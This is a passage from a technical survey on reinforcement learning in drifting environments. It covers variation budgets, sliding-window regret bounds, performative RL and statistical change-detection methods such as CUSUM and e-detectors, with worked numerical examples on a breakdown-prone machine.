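Ornik and Topcu also tested a deliberate overestimate. An agent chose among five options for 10,000 steps. One always gave a reward of 1, and the others gave larger rewards with probabilities that rose and fell. The assumed limit on change was 0.25 per step, at least 2.5 times the true maximum for every option and at least 6.5 times for one of them. The agent still earned 25% more reward than one that assumed fixed probabilities and had no bonus for exploring. This shows that a loose limit can be useful, but the test didn't include an agent with the right limit, so it doesn't show how much reward the overestimate lost. The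 assumed limit also determined how much the agent remembered, which was only five outcomes per option.

### A web agent that needs the budget in advance

The same assumption appears in recent work on web agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on websites. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether such agents can still use previously learned procedures after a site changes. To explain how an agent could adapt, the paper analyses an idealised sliding-window learner called SWOP, which plans optimistically from recent episodes but is penalised for departing from a reference policy.

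Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, they combine the variation in rewards and transitions into $V_K = B_r + HB_p$. Apart from a term for chance, the regret is of order

$$H^2 S K\sqrt{\frac{A}{W}} + H\,W\,V_K ,$$

which has the same form as the bound above. With the best window, this grows as $K^{2/3}(V_K+1)^{1/3}$. The theorem requires the operator to fix the window before the run as a function of $V_K$, and Chen and colleagues call this window "oracle-tuned". They are open about the assumption, but don't say how an operator could find $V_K$.

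A release calendar might justify a drift budget, although this calculation is not from the paper. If a site changes only when its developers publish a new version, each release can change a mean reward by at most 1 and a next-state distribution by at most 2. With ten steps per episode, each release adds at most 21 to $V_K$, so four releases over 1,000 episodes give a budget of 84. This justifies the budget, but the resulting guarantee is useless. For 100 states and ten actions, the formula gives a window of about 1,100 episodes, which is longer than the whole run, so SWOP would never discard any data. Even without its constants, the bound is then about a million, while the total reward available is 10,000. Websites also change between releases. For example, one of the benchmark's tests adds pop-up windows that block the agent while it works.

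The theorem doesn't cover MPCR, the method that Chen and colleagues tested on real web software. MPCR reranks candidate actions using evidence from the current page. It raised the average success rate from 37.9% to 41.3% with the same library of learned procedures. The comparison covered six fixed conditions, such as the original site and a version with altered page elements, so it tested how well the agent chose actions rather than whether anyone could set a window from $V_K$.

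### What a wrong limit costs a robust plan

If the operator underestimates the drift, a sliding-window theorem still gives a bound on regret, but a higher one. A robust guarantee, however, no longer holds once the dynamics leave the uncertainty set.

The machine's moving uncertainty set shows the effect. The true rate limit is 0.00004 per step, and the estimate of $q$ is 0.10. The set allows for sampling error, drift within the window and 1,000 more steps of drift. The operator chooses the best window for the assumed rate. The discount factor is still 0.99.

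| Assumed rate | Highest $q$ in the set | Robust policy | Stated guarantee | Guarantee at the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.20 | Full speed | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Eight times too high | 0.42 | Low speed | 80 | 80 |
| Eight times too low | 0.14 | Full speed | 87.7 | 80.0 |

Overestimating the rate gives a true guarantee but makes the plan more cautious. That caution lowers the value by about 11 if $q$ stays at 0.10. Widening the set further does not increase this loss, because the policy stays the same. Underestimating the rate makes the operator more confident by raising the stated guarantee to 87.7, but $q$ could reach 0.25 and reduce the value to about 80.

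The machine's actual value falls gradually as $q$ leaves the set, so a small excess does little harm. In general, though, a planner can't count on this, because Zouitine and colleagues' bound on changes in a policy's value is too weak to rule out a large loss. A robust planner who is unsure of the limit therefore has to enlarge the set beforehand.

### When the environment responds to the agent

Both the budget and these calculations assume that the agent's behaviour doesn't cause the drift. This assumption can fail, as in an example from Cheung and colleagues where an advertisement becomes less effective if users see it too often. They suggest adding the number of recent displays to the state, so that the decline becomes part of the MDP and uses none of the budget. This works when the designer knows what the response depends on and can record it. It also increases the number of states, from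 1,000 to 51,000 if there are 1,000 possible levels of remaining advertising money and up to 50 recent displays.

Other responses are harder to describe as a state. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of recommender systems that change who uses a platform and how, and self-driving cars that change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. In their model, the rewards and transition kernel are functions of the deployed policy. They contrast this with learning under a variation budget, where changes can be arbitrary as long as their number or total size is limited.

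Their main assumption limits the response instead. Let $d$ be a policy's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. For any two policies with occupancy measures $d$ and $d'$,

$$\|P_d - P_{d'}\|_2 \le \varepsilon_p \|d - d'\|_2 ,$$

and a similar limit applies to rewards. The sensitivity $\varepsilon_p$ shows how strongly the dynamics react to a change of policy.

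In this model, the dynamics stay constant as long as the policy does. A log collected under one policy would therefore show no drift, whatever the value of $\varepsilon_p$, so it couldn't justify a budget for a learner that changes its policy. For example, if a shop has always charged the same price, its records may show steady demand, but they contain no evidence of how a rival would respond to daily price changes.

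The assumption does lead to a budget if the learner's own changes are limited. Adding up the changes between deployments, and allowing for the different ways of measuring distance, gives

$$B_p \le \sqrt{S}\,\varepsilon_p \sum_k \|d_{k+1} - d_k\|_2 .$$

This inequality is derived here, not taken from the paper. The budget depends on how far the learner's policy moves. Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining, in which the learner keeps optimising for the environment its last policy produced, converges to a stable policy at an exponential rate. The sum on the right of the inequality therefore stays finite however many times the learner retrains.

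The proof needs an objective with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|_2^2$. For two states with two actions each, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed rewards and a sensitivity of only 0.01, the theorem requires $\lambda$ to exceed about 34,000. This makes the penalty at least 420,000, while the total reward is at most 10, so the learner would in effect ignore the reward and spread its visits evenly. The paper's experiments study smaller penalties, but the theorem gives no practical budget.

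A learner designed to keep adapting has a further problem if its own policy changes shift the dynamics. This derivation, too, is not from a paper. SWUCRL2-CW replans at least once every $W$ steps. If each new policy shifts the dynamics by $\kappa$, the variation $B$ is at least about $\kappa T/W$, so the term $BW$ in the regret bound is at least about $\kappa T$. A longer window means fewer policy changes, but it also keeps data from before each change in use for longer, and the two effects cancel. No choice of window therefore makes the bound on regret per step go to zero. The usual guarantee gives no assurance here, though the learner might still do well.

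People also take time to adjust. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the new dynamics depend on both the current policy and the previous dynamics. If a new policy is then kept fixed, each round's change in the dynamics is at most $\epsilon$ times the one before, for some $\epsilon$ below 1, so the total drift can be up to $1/(1-\epsilon)$ times the first round's change. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, the total can be ten times the first change, and as little as 41% of it may happen in the first five rounds. A short trial of a new policy could therefore miss much of the drift it causes. Rank and colleagues propose deploying each policy several times before retraining and combining the samples from those rounds. In their simulations, this converged significantly faster than earlier methods.

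The SWOP theorem allows the environment to respond to earlier episodes, including the agent's actions in them, as long as it is set before each episode begins. But then $V_K$ may depend on the agent's actions, which depend on the window that the operator had to choose using $V_K$. The operator can avoid this circular dependence only with an upper bound on $V_K$ that holds whatever the agent does.

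Even with a correct budget, low regret is weaker evidence of good performance when the environment responds to the learner's policy. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. If the learner chooses the first action with probability $\theta$, that action pays $\tfrac12 - \epsilon\theta$ and the second pays $\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta$, where $\epsilon$ is now a small positive constant. A learner that always chooses the second action earns $\tfrac12$ per step. With the rewards frozen at those values, the first action also pays $\tfrac12$, so the learner has no dynamic regret. But choosing the first action a quarter of the time would earn $\tfrac12 + \epsilon/8$ per step, because it makes the second action pay more.

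Always choosing the second action is stable, because it is a best response to the environment it produces, but it isn't optimal. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extend the convergence result to problems with many states, but their method also finds a stable policy, which may not be optimal. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that all the earlier work it reviews has this limitation and aims for the optimal policy instead.

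A robust plan whose uncertainty set is rectangular by state-action pair already allows for a nature that reacts to every action, so it also covers users or competitors who respond to the agent. This holds only if their reactions stay inside the set, which an operator can't confirm from a log of an earlier policy. Such a log isn't enough to measure the sensitivity $\varepsilon_p$ either, because the operator has to deploy at least two different policies and wait for the environment to respond to each.

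## Can a drift budget be checked during deployment?

An operator can use deployment data to detect that the dynamics have probably exceeded the drift budget, but no amount of data can show that they will stay within it. The grounds for trusting a budget therefore have to come from something other than monitoring.

### Why data can refute a budget but not confirm it

Suppose two machines behave identically until tomorrow, when $q$ jumps from 0.10 to 0.90 on one of them. Today's records are equally likely under both, so no test of those records can tell the machines apart.

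This limits any certificate, because a procedure that rarely certifies machines that will exceed the drift limit must also rarely certify steady ones (the argument is not from a paper). Suppose a procedure certifies that total drift will stay below 0.4, and has at most a 5% chance of certifying a machine that will exceed that limit. It then has at most a 5% chance of certifying the machine that is about to jump. The steady machine has produced the same data, so its chance of being certified is also at most 5%.

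Even after the run ends, the log cannot give a useful upper bound on past variation, because some drift cannot be detected from it, as when nature redraws $q$ before every visit. If the dynamics have already exceeded the budget, however, the budget stays refuted, because accumulated variation never decreases.

Statisticians know this asymmetry from other problems. In *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, Donoho (1988) showed that data can support the claim that a distribution has at least three peaks, but generally can't establish an upper limit on the number of peaks. He obtained the lower limit by finding the smallest number of peaks among all distributions that fit the data.

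An upper limit on the variation so far requires an assumption that the data can't supply. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* explains that there is usually no useful confidence band for an arbitrary curve without some restriction, such as a bound on its smoothness. A limit on the rate of drift is one such restriction. Another is that wear only goes one way. If $q$ can only rise, its variation so far is twice its net rise, and an operator can estimate both upper and lower limits on that rise. Either assumption could stop holding later in the deployment.

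Other changes are undetectable because of the agent's policy. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change "dormant" if the deployed policy would produce exactly the same distribution of observations with or without it. For example, a robot's motor could lose most of its strength unnoticed if the current task never uses it. More data from the same policy would not reveal the change.

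### A variation audit

Donoho's approach suggests a simple way to test a budget. The audit described here is a construction for this purpose, not a published method.

Take one state-action pair, such as running the machine at full speed, and group its visits into blocks of $n$. Let $\hat q_j$ be the breakdown frequency in block $j$. If there will be $K$ blocks in all, Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals of radius

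$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40K)}{2n}}$$

that all hold together with probability at least 95%. Each one covers the average of $q$ over its block. After $k$ blocks, the audit total is the variation of the steadiest path that passes through every interval so far:

$$V_k = \min\Bigl\{\, 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} |x_{j+1} - x_j| \;:\; |x_j - \hat q_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } j \le k \Bigr\}.$$

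The factor of 2 converts changes in $q$ to L1 distance. If the intervals hold, the true block averages form one of these paths. Averaging smooths a path, so the block averages vary no more than $q$ does, and the true variation is at least $V_k$. The operator raises an alarm when $V_k$ exceeds the budget. If the budget is correct, the chance of a false alarm during the whole run is at most 5%.

With several pairs, the operator divides the 5% among them and compares the largest total with the budget. Adding the totals would be a mistake because the budget includes only the largest change at each step.

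The table shows the expected audit results for ten blocks of 1,000 full-speed runs, if the frequencies matched their expected values. The radius is about 0.055.

| History of $q$ | True variation | Audit total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| One jump from 0.10 to 0.30 between blocks | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Even rise from 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Switches between 0.10 and 0.30 every 1,000 runs | 3.6 | 1.6 |
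| Switches between 0.10 and 0.15 every 1,000 runs | 0.9 | 0 |
| Switches between 0.10 and 0.30 every 50 runs | about 80 | 0 |

Three of these histories exceed a budget of 0.4, but the audit detects only one of them. The audit ignores any movement smaller than about 0.11, however often it happens, to avoid the upward bias of adding up raw differences. Longer blocks would reveal smaller changes but average out more of the fast ones.

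Drift that an audit misses can be harmful. In the environment Mao and colleagues use to prove their lower bound on regret, each change is just too small for a learner to identify before the next one. An audit that detects no drift therefore doesn't rule out the kind of environment that makes the regret bounds as large as they are.

### How many observations a change takes

Detecting a single change is easier than measuring total variation, but small changes still need a lot of data. Suppose an operator compares breakdown frequencies before and after a suspected change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The standard formula requires about

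$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{q_1(1-q_1) + q_2(1-q_2)}{(q_2-q_1)^2}$$

observations on each side. For a rise from 0.10 to 0.30, that is about 60. For a rise to 0.12, it is about 3,800. A change one-tenth as large takes about 65 times as much data.

Monitoring more pairs raises these numbers only moderately, roughly tripling them to about 180 and 11,700 visits when 1,000 pairs share the 5%. Rare visits delay detection much more. If the agent visits each of the 1,000 pairs once every 1,000 steps, even the large change takes about 180,000 steps to detect. Monitoring therefore works worst for pairs the policy rarely visits, such as those in an emergency procedure used once a year.

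### Testing whether the best policy has changed

An operator may care more about whether the best decisions have changed than whether the kernel has. In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) developed a test for this that uses recorded data. The null hypothesis is that the optimal Q-function, the value of taking each action in each state and acting optimally afterwards, stays constant over a period. The kernel could change while the optimal Q-function stays constant, so the test checks something different from a variation budget.

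For every candidate change point $u$ between the start $T_0$ and the end $T$ of the data, except those near the ends, the method estimates the optimal Q-function from the data before $u$ and again from the data after $u$. It then calculates

$$\max_{u}\ \sqrt{\frac{(u-T_0)(T-u)}{(T-T_0)^2}}\ \times\ \bigl(\text{average of } |\hat Q_{\text{before}} - \hat Q_{\text{after}}| \text{ over the observed pairs}\bigr).$$

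The square root gives less weight to splits that leave little data on one side. Two other versions use the largest difference instead of the average, and one of them first divides each difference by its standard error. To find out how large the statistic could be by chance, the method simulates it many times with random noise in place of real change.

To find the most recent change, Li and colleagues apply the test to a short final stretch of data and lengthen the stretch until the test detects a change. They then learn a policy from the longest stretch in which it detected none. In simulations with 25 or 100 subjects and a change halfway through 100 time points, the test kept false alarms near 5%. It detected gradual changes less often than abrupt ones. In a second simulation, it raised too many false alarms when the stretch began exactly at the change, because the states had not yet settled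 into their new pattern.

Li and colleagues also applied the method to the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which an app sent activity suggestions to medical interns in randomly chosen weeks. The interns might have become used to the messages or tired of them. The researchers learned policies from the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how many steps a day each policy would produce. The results below are for a discount factor of 0.9.

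| Specialty | Interns | Change detected | Policy from recent data | Policy from all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 141 | Yes | 8,237 | 8,108 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | Yes | 7,883 | 7,925 |
| Family practice | 125 | No | 8,063 | 8,063 |

Discarding the older data helped in emergency medicine but not in paediatrics. Li and colleagues explain that the paediatrics data probably contained two changes, the second of which largely reversed the first, so the oldest data became relevant again. The differences are small, and they were estimated statistically rather than measured by deploying the policies. The family practice result shows only that those data are compatible with a constant Q-function.

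The study also randomized each week whether to send a suggestion, so its data covered both actions throughout. Most deployments lack this advantage, since a policy that always takes its preferred action provides no data for comparing the two.

### Monitoring continuously

These sample sizes and tests assume that the operator tests the data only once. An operator who tested each of 100 independent batches at the 5% level would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential methods allow continuous checking.

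The classic one is CUSUM, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write as

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(X_t)}{p_{\text{before}}(X_t)}\ \max\{M_{t-1}, 1\}.$$

Each observation $X_t$ multiplies the score by the ratio of its probability after the change to its probability before. For a rise in $q$ from 0.10 to 0.30, a breakdown triples the score and a run without one multiplies it by 0.78. Without the maximum, a long period without breakdowns would push the starting score below 1 and delay a later alarm.

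The operator raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 100,000, the average time to a false alarm (the average run length) is at least 100,000 runs. By a rough calculation, CUSUM detects the rise to 0.30 after about 75 full-speed runs, and a version designed for a rise to 0.12 takes about 5,500 to detect that smaller rise.

To use CUSUM, the operator must know both distributions. Test martingales relax this requirement by treating monitoring as a series of bets against a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that $q$ never exceeds 0.20, the upper limit of a robust planner's uncertainty set. The operator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each breakdown and by 0.875 after each run without one. While $q$ is at most 0.20, the stake cannot grow on average, however $q$ changes. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches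 20 is at most 5%, however long the operator watches. If $q$ is 0.30 from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 106 runs.

But if $q$ stays at 0.10 for the first 1,000 runs, the stake falls to about $e^{-80}$ and takes thousands of runs to recover. Shin and colleagues solve this by continually starting new bets and combining them into an "e-detector". Their CUSUM version uses the same maximum as above. With an average run length of at least 100,000, it takes about 410 runs to detect a $q$ of 0.30. This guarantee is weaker, because false alarms are rare on average but certain to happen eventually.

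The method doesn't require independent data or a precise model of normal behaviour. Shin and colleagues tested it on the score differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no game's difference exceeded 80 points and that the average was at most −1 before any improvement. The detector raised its alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the team's star player, LeBron James, returned.

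Monitoring an uncertainty set in this way is more practical than monitoring a variation budget. The hypothesis concerns where $q$ is, not how far it has moved, so small fluctuations inside the set neither trigger an alarm nor need to be counted. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) describes similar monitoring for predictive models, where the operator sets an acceptable level of risk in advance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that harmless shifts should not trigger costly interventions.

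Valid statistics can still perform badly if their assumptions don't fit the data. Operators often know normal behaviour only from a fixed sample of old data, and comparing every new observation with that sample makes the comparisons dependent. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) adjusts the bets for this dependence, because multiplying individually valid bets can break the guarantee. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), e-detectors applied to real forecasting data raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends counting a deployed monitor's alarms on clean data before relying on the monitor.

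### Detecting changes in an agent's environment

A learning agent's data change when its policy changes, as well as when the environment drifts. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) separates the two by comparing trajectories under an unchanged policy. If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, any trajectory not seen before reveals a change in the environment. If transitions are random, the monitor has to compare distributions of trajectories, and it still can't detect changes in the effects of actions that the policy avoids.

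Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, add deliberate exploration. Their method runs an ordinary learning algorithm but sets aside occasional probing episodes, in which the agent chooses every action at random. It uses the probing data only to look for changes in the mean reward or next-state probabilities of each state-action pair at each step of an episode. When it finds one, it restarts the learner. This is more direct than MASTER's reward-based tests, which almost never trigger. (The paper also reports an error in MASTER's regret proof that the authors believe cannot be fixed.)

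For $N_T$ abrupt changes over $T$ episodes, DARLING's regret is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3N_TT}$, which matches a lower bound in the same paper. The result assumes that random actions reach every state with at least some minimum probability at every step, and that changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect data between them. These conditions replace a variation budget, but users cannot confirm them from data in advance either.

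In tests on ten problems over 50,000 episodes, DARLING earned more reward than its competitors under abrupt changes and also did well under gradual drift. It isn't clear that detection was the reason. For ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, the published formula (with natural logarithms) schedules one probing episode in about 2,600, or 20 in the whole run if there is no alarm. That gives an average of half an observation for each pair at each step, while the published threshold needs at least 14 observations of the same quantity to trigger. In a problem of this size, the choice of base learner is a more likely explanation. (These calculations are not from the paper.)

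Nguyen and Huynh use targeted probes instead of random actions. Their agent has a library of short manoeuvres that each exercise one mechanism, such as a motor. It compares the response with predictions for a healthy and a faulty mechanism, updates the probability of each fault, and picks the next manoeuvre that should most reduce expected risk per unit of cost. It then uses further probes to estimate how much strength the faulty mechanism has left. This approach needs far fewer observations than testing every pair, but it assumes that at most one mechanism has changed and that the agent has good models of the possible faults.

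### The conflict between caution and checking

A robust plan avoids the actions an operator would have to try to find out whether they are still dangerous. An operator running the machine at low speed would need about 60 full-speed runs, and a similar amount of older data, to notice that $q$ had fallen from 0.30 to 0.10. If $q$ is still 0.30, each of these runs loses only about 0.04 of reward compared with low speed, or 2.4 in total, but together they cause about 18 breakdowns. The check is easy to justify if breakdowns are merely inconvenient, but if they can injure someone, the reason for running at low speed is also a reason not to check.

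Leaving $q$ unmonitored doesn't weaken the current plan's guarantee, because the value of 80 at low speed doesn't depend on $q$. It becomes a problem when the operator wants to earn more or a new task requires full speed, since the last observations of $q$ may be very old by then. DARLING's random probes would keep the data fresh, but a cautious operator may be unable to allow random actions. The operator could instead run targeted probes in a safe setting, such as with the machine unloaded, provided that the fault also shows up there.

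### What an alarm can and cannot do

An alarm can justify widening the uncertainty set, restarting the learner or handing control to a person. If the test of $q \le 0.20$ raises an alarm, the operator can widen the set to $q \le 0.30$ and switch to low speed, which guarantees 80 from then on. Nguyen and Huynh's agent makes a similar choice for each possible task. It calculates a cautious lower limit on the return, about 4.4 standard deviations below the predicted return at 95% confidence, and switches to a fallback policy if the limit is too low. The fallback must still work under the changed dynamics.

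*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that detection and response are separate decisions, and a good detector can trigger a bad response. In the forecasting study with 135 alarms, the automatic response caused the damage, and the paper found no existing method that limits the harm from responding to false alarms. The paediatrics data show that discarding old data can be a mistake even when the change is real. Handing over to a person too often also does harm, since people may stop taking the alarms seriously.

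Responding to an alarm cannot undo the harm that occurred before it. In the 75 runs that CUSUM needs to detect a rise to 0.30, the machine breaks down about 22 times instead of seven or eight. The guarantee calculated from the old budget also stopped holding as soon as the dynamics exceeded that budget. The operator needs a new budget, but the audit gives only a lower limit on the drift so far. Doubling the old figure might be sensible, but the data that showed the first budget was too small cannot show that the new one is large enough.
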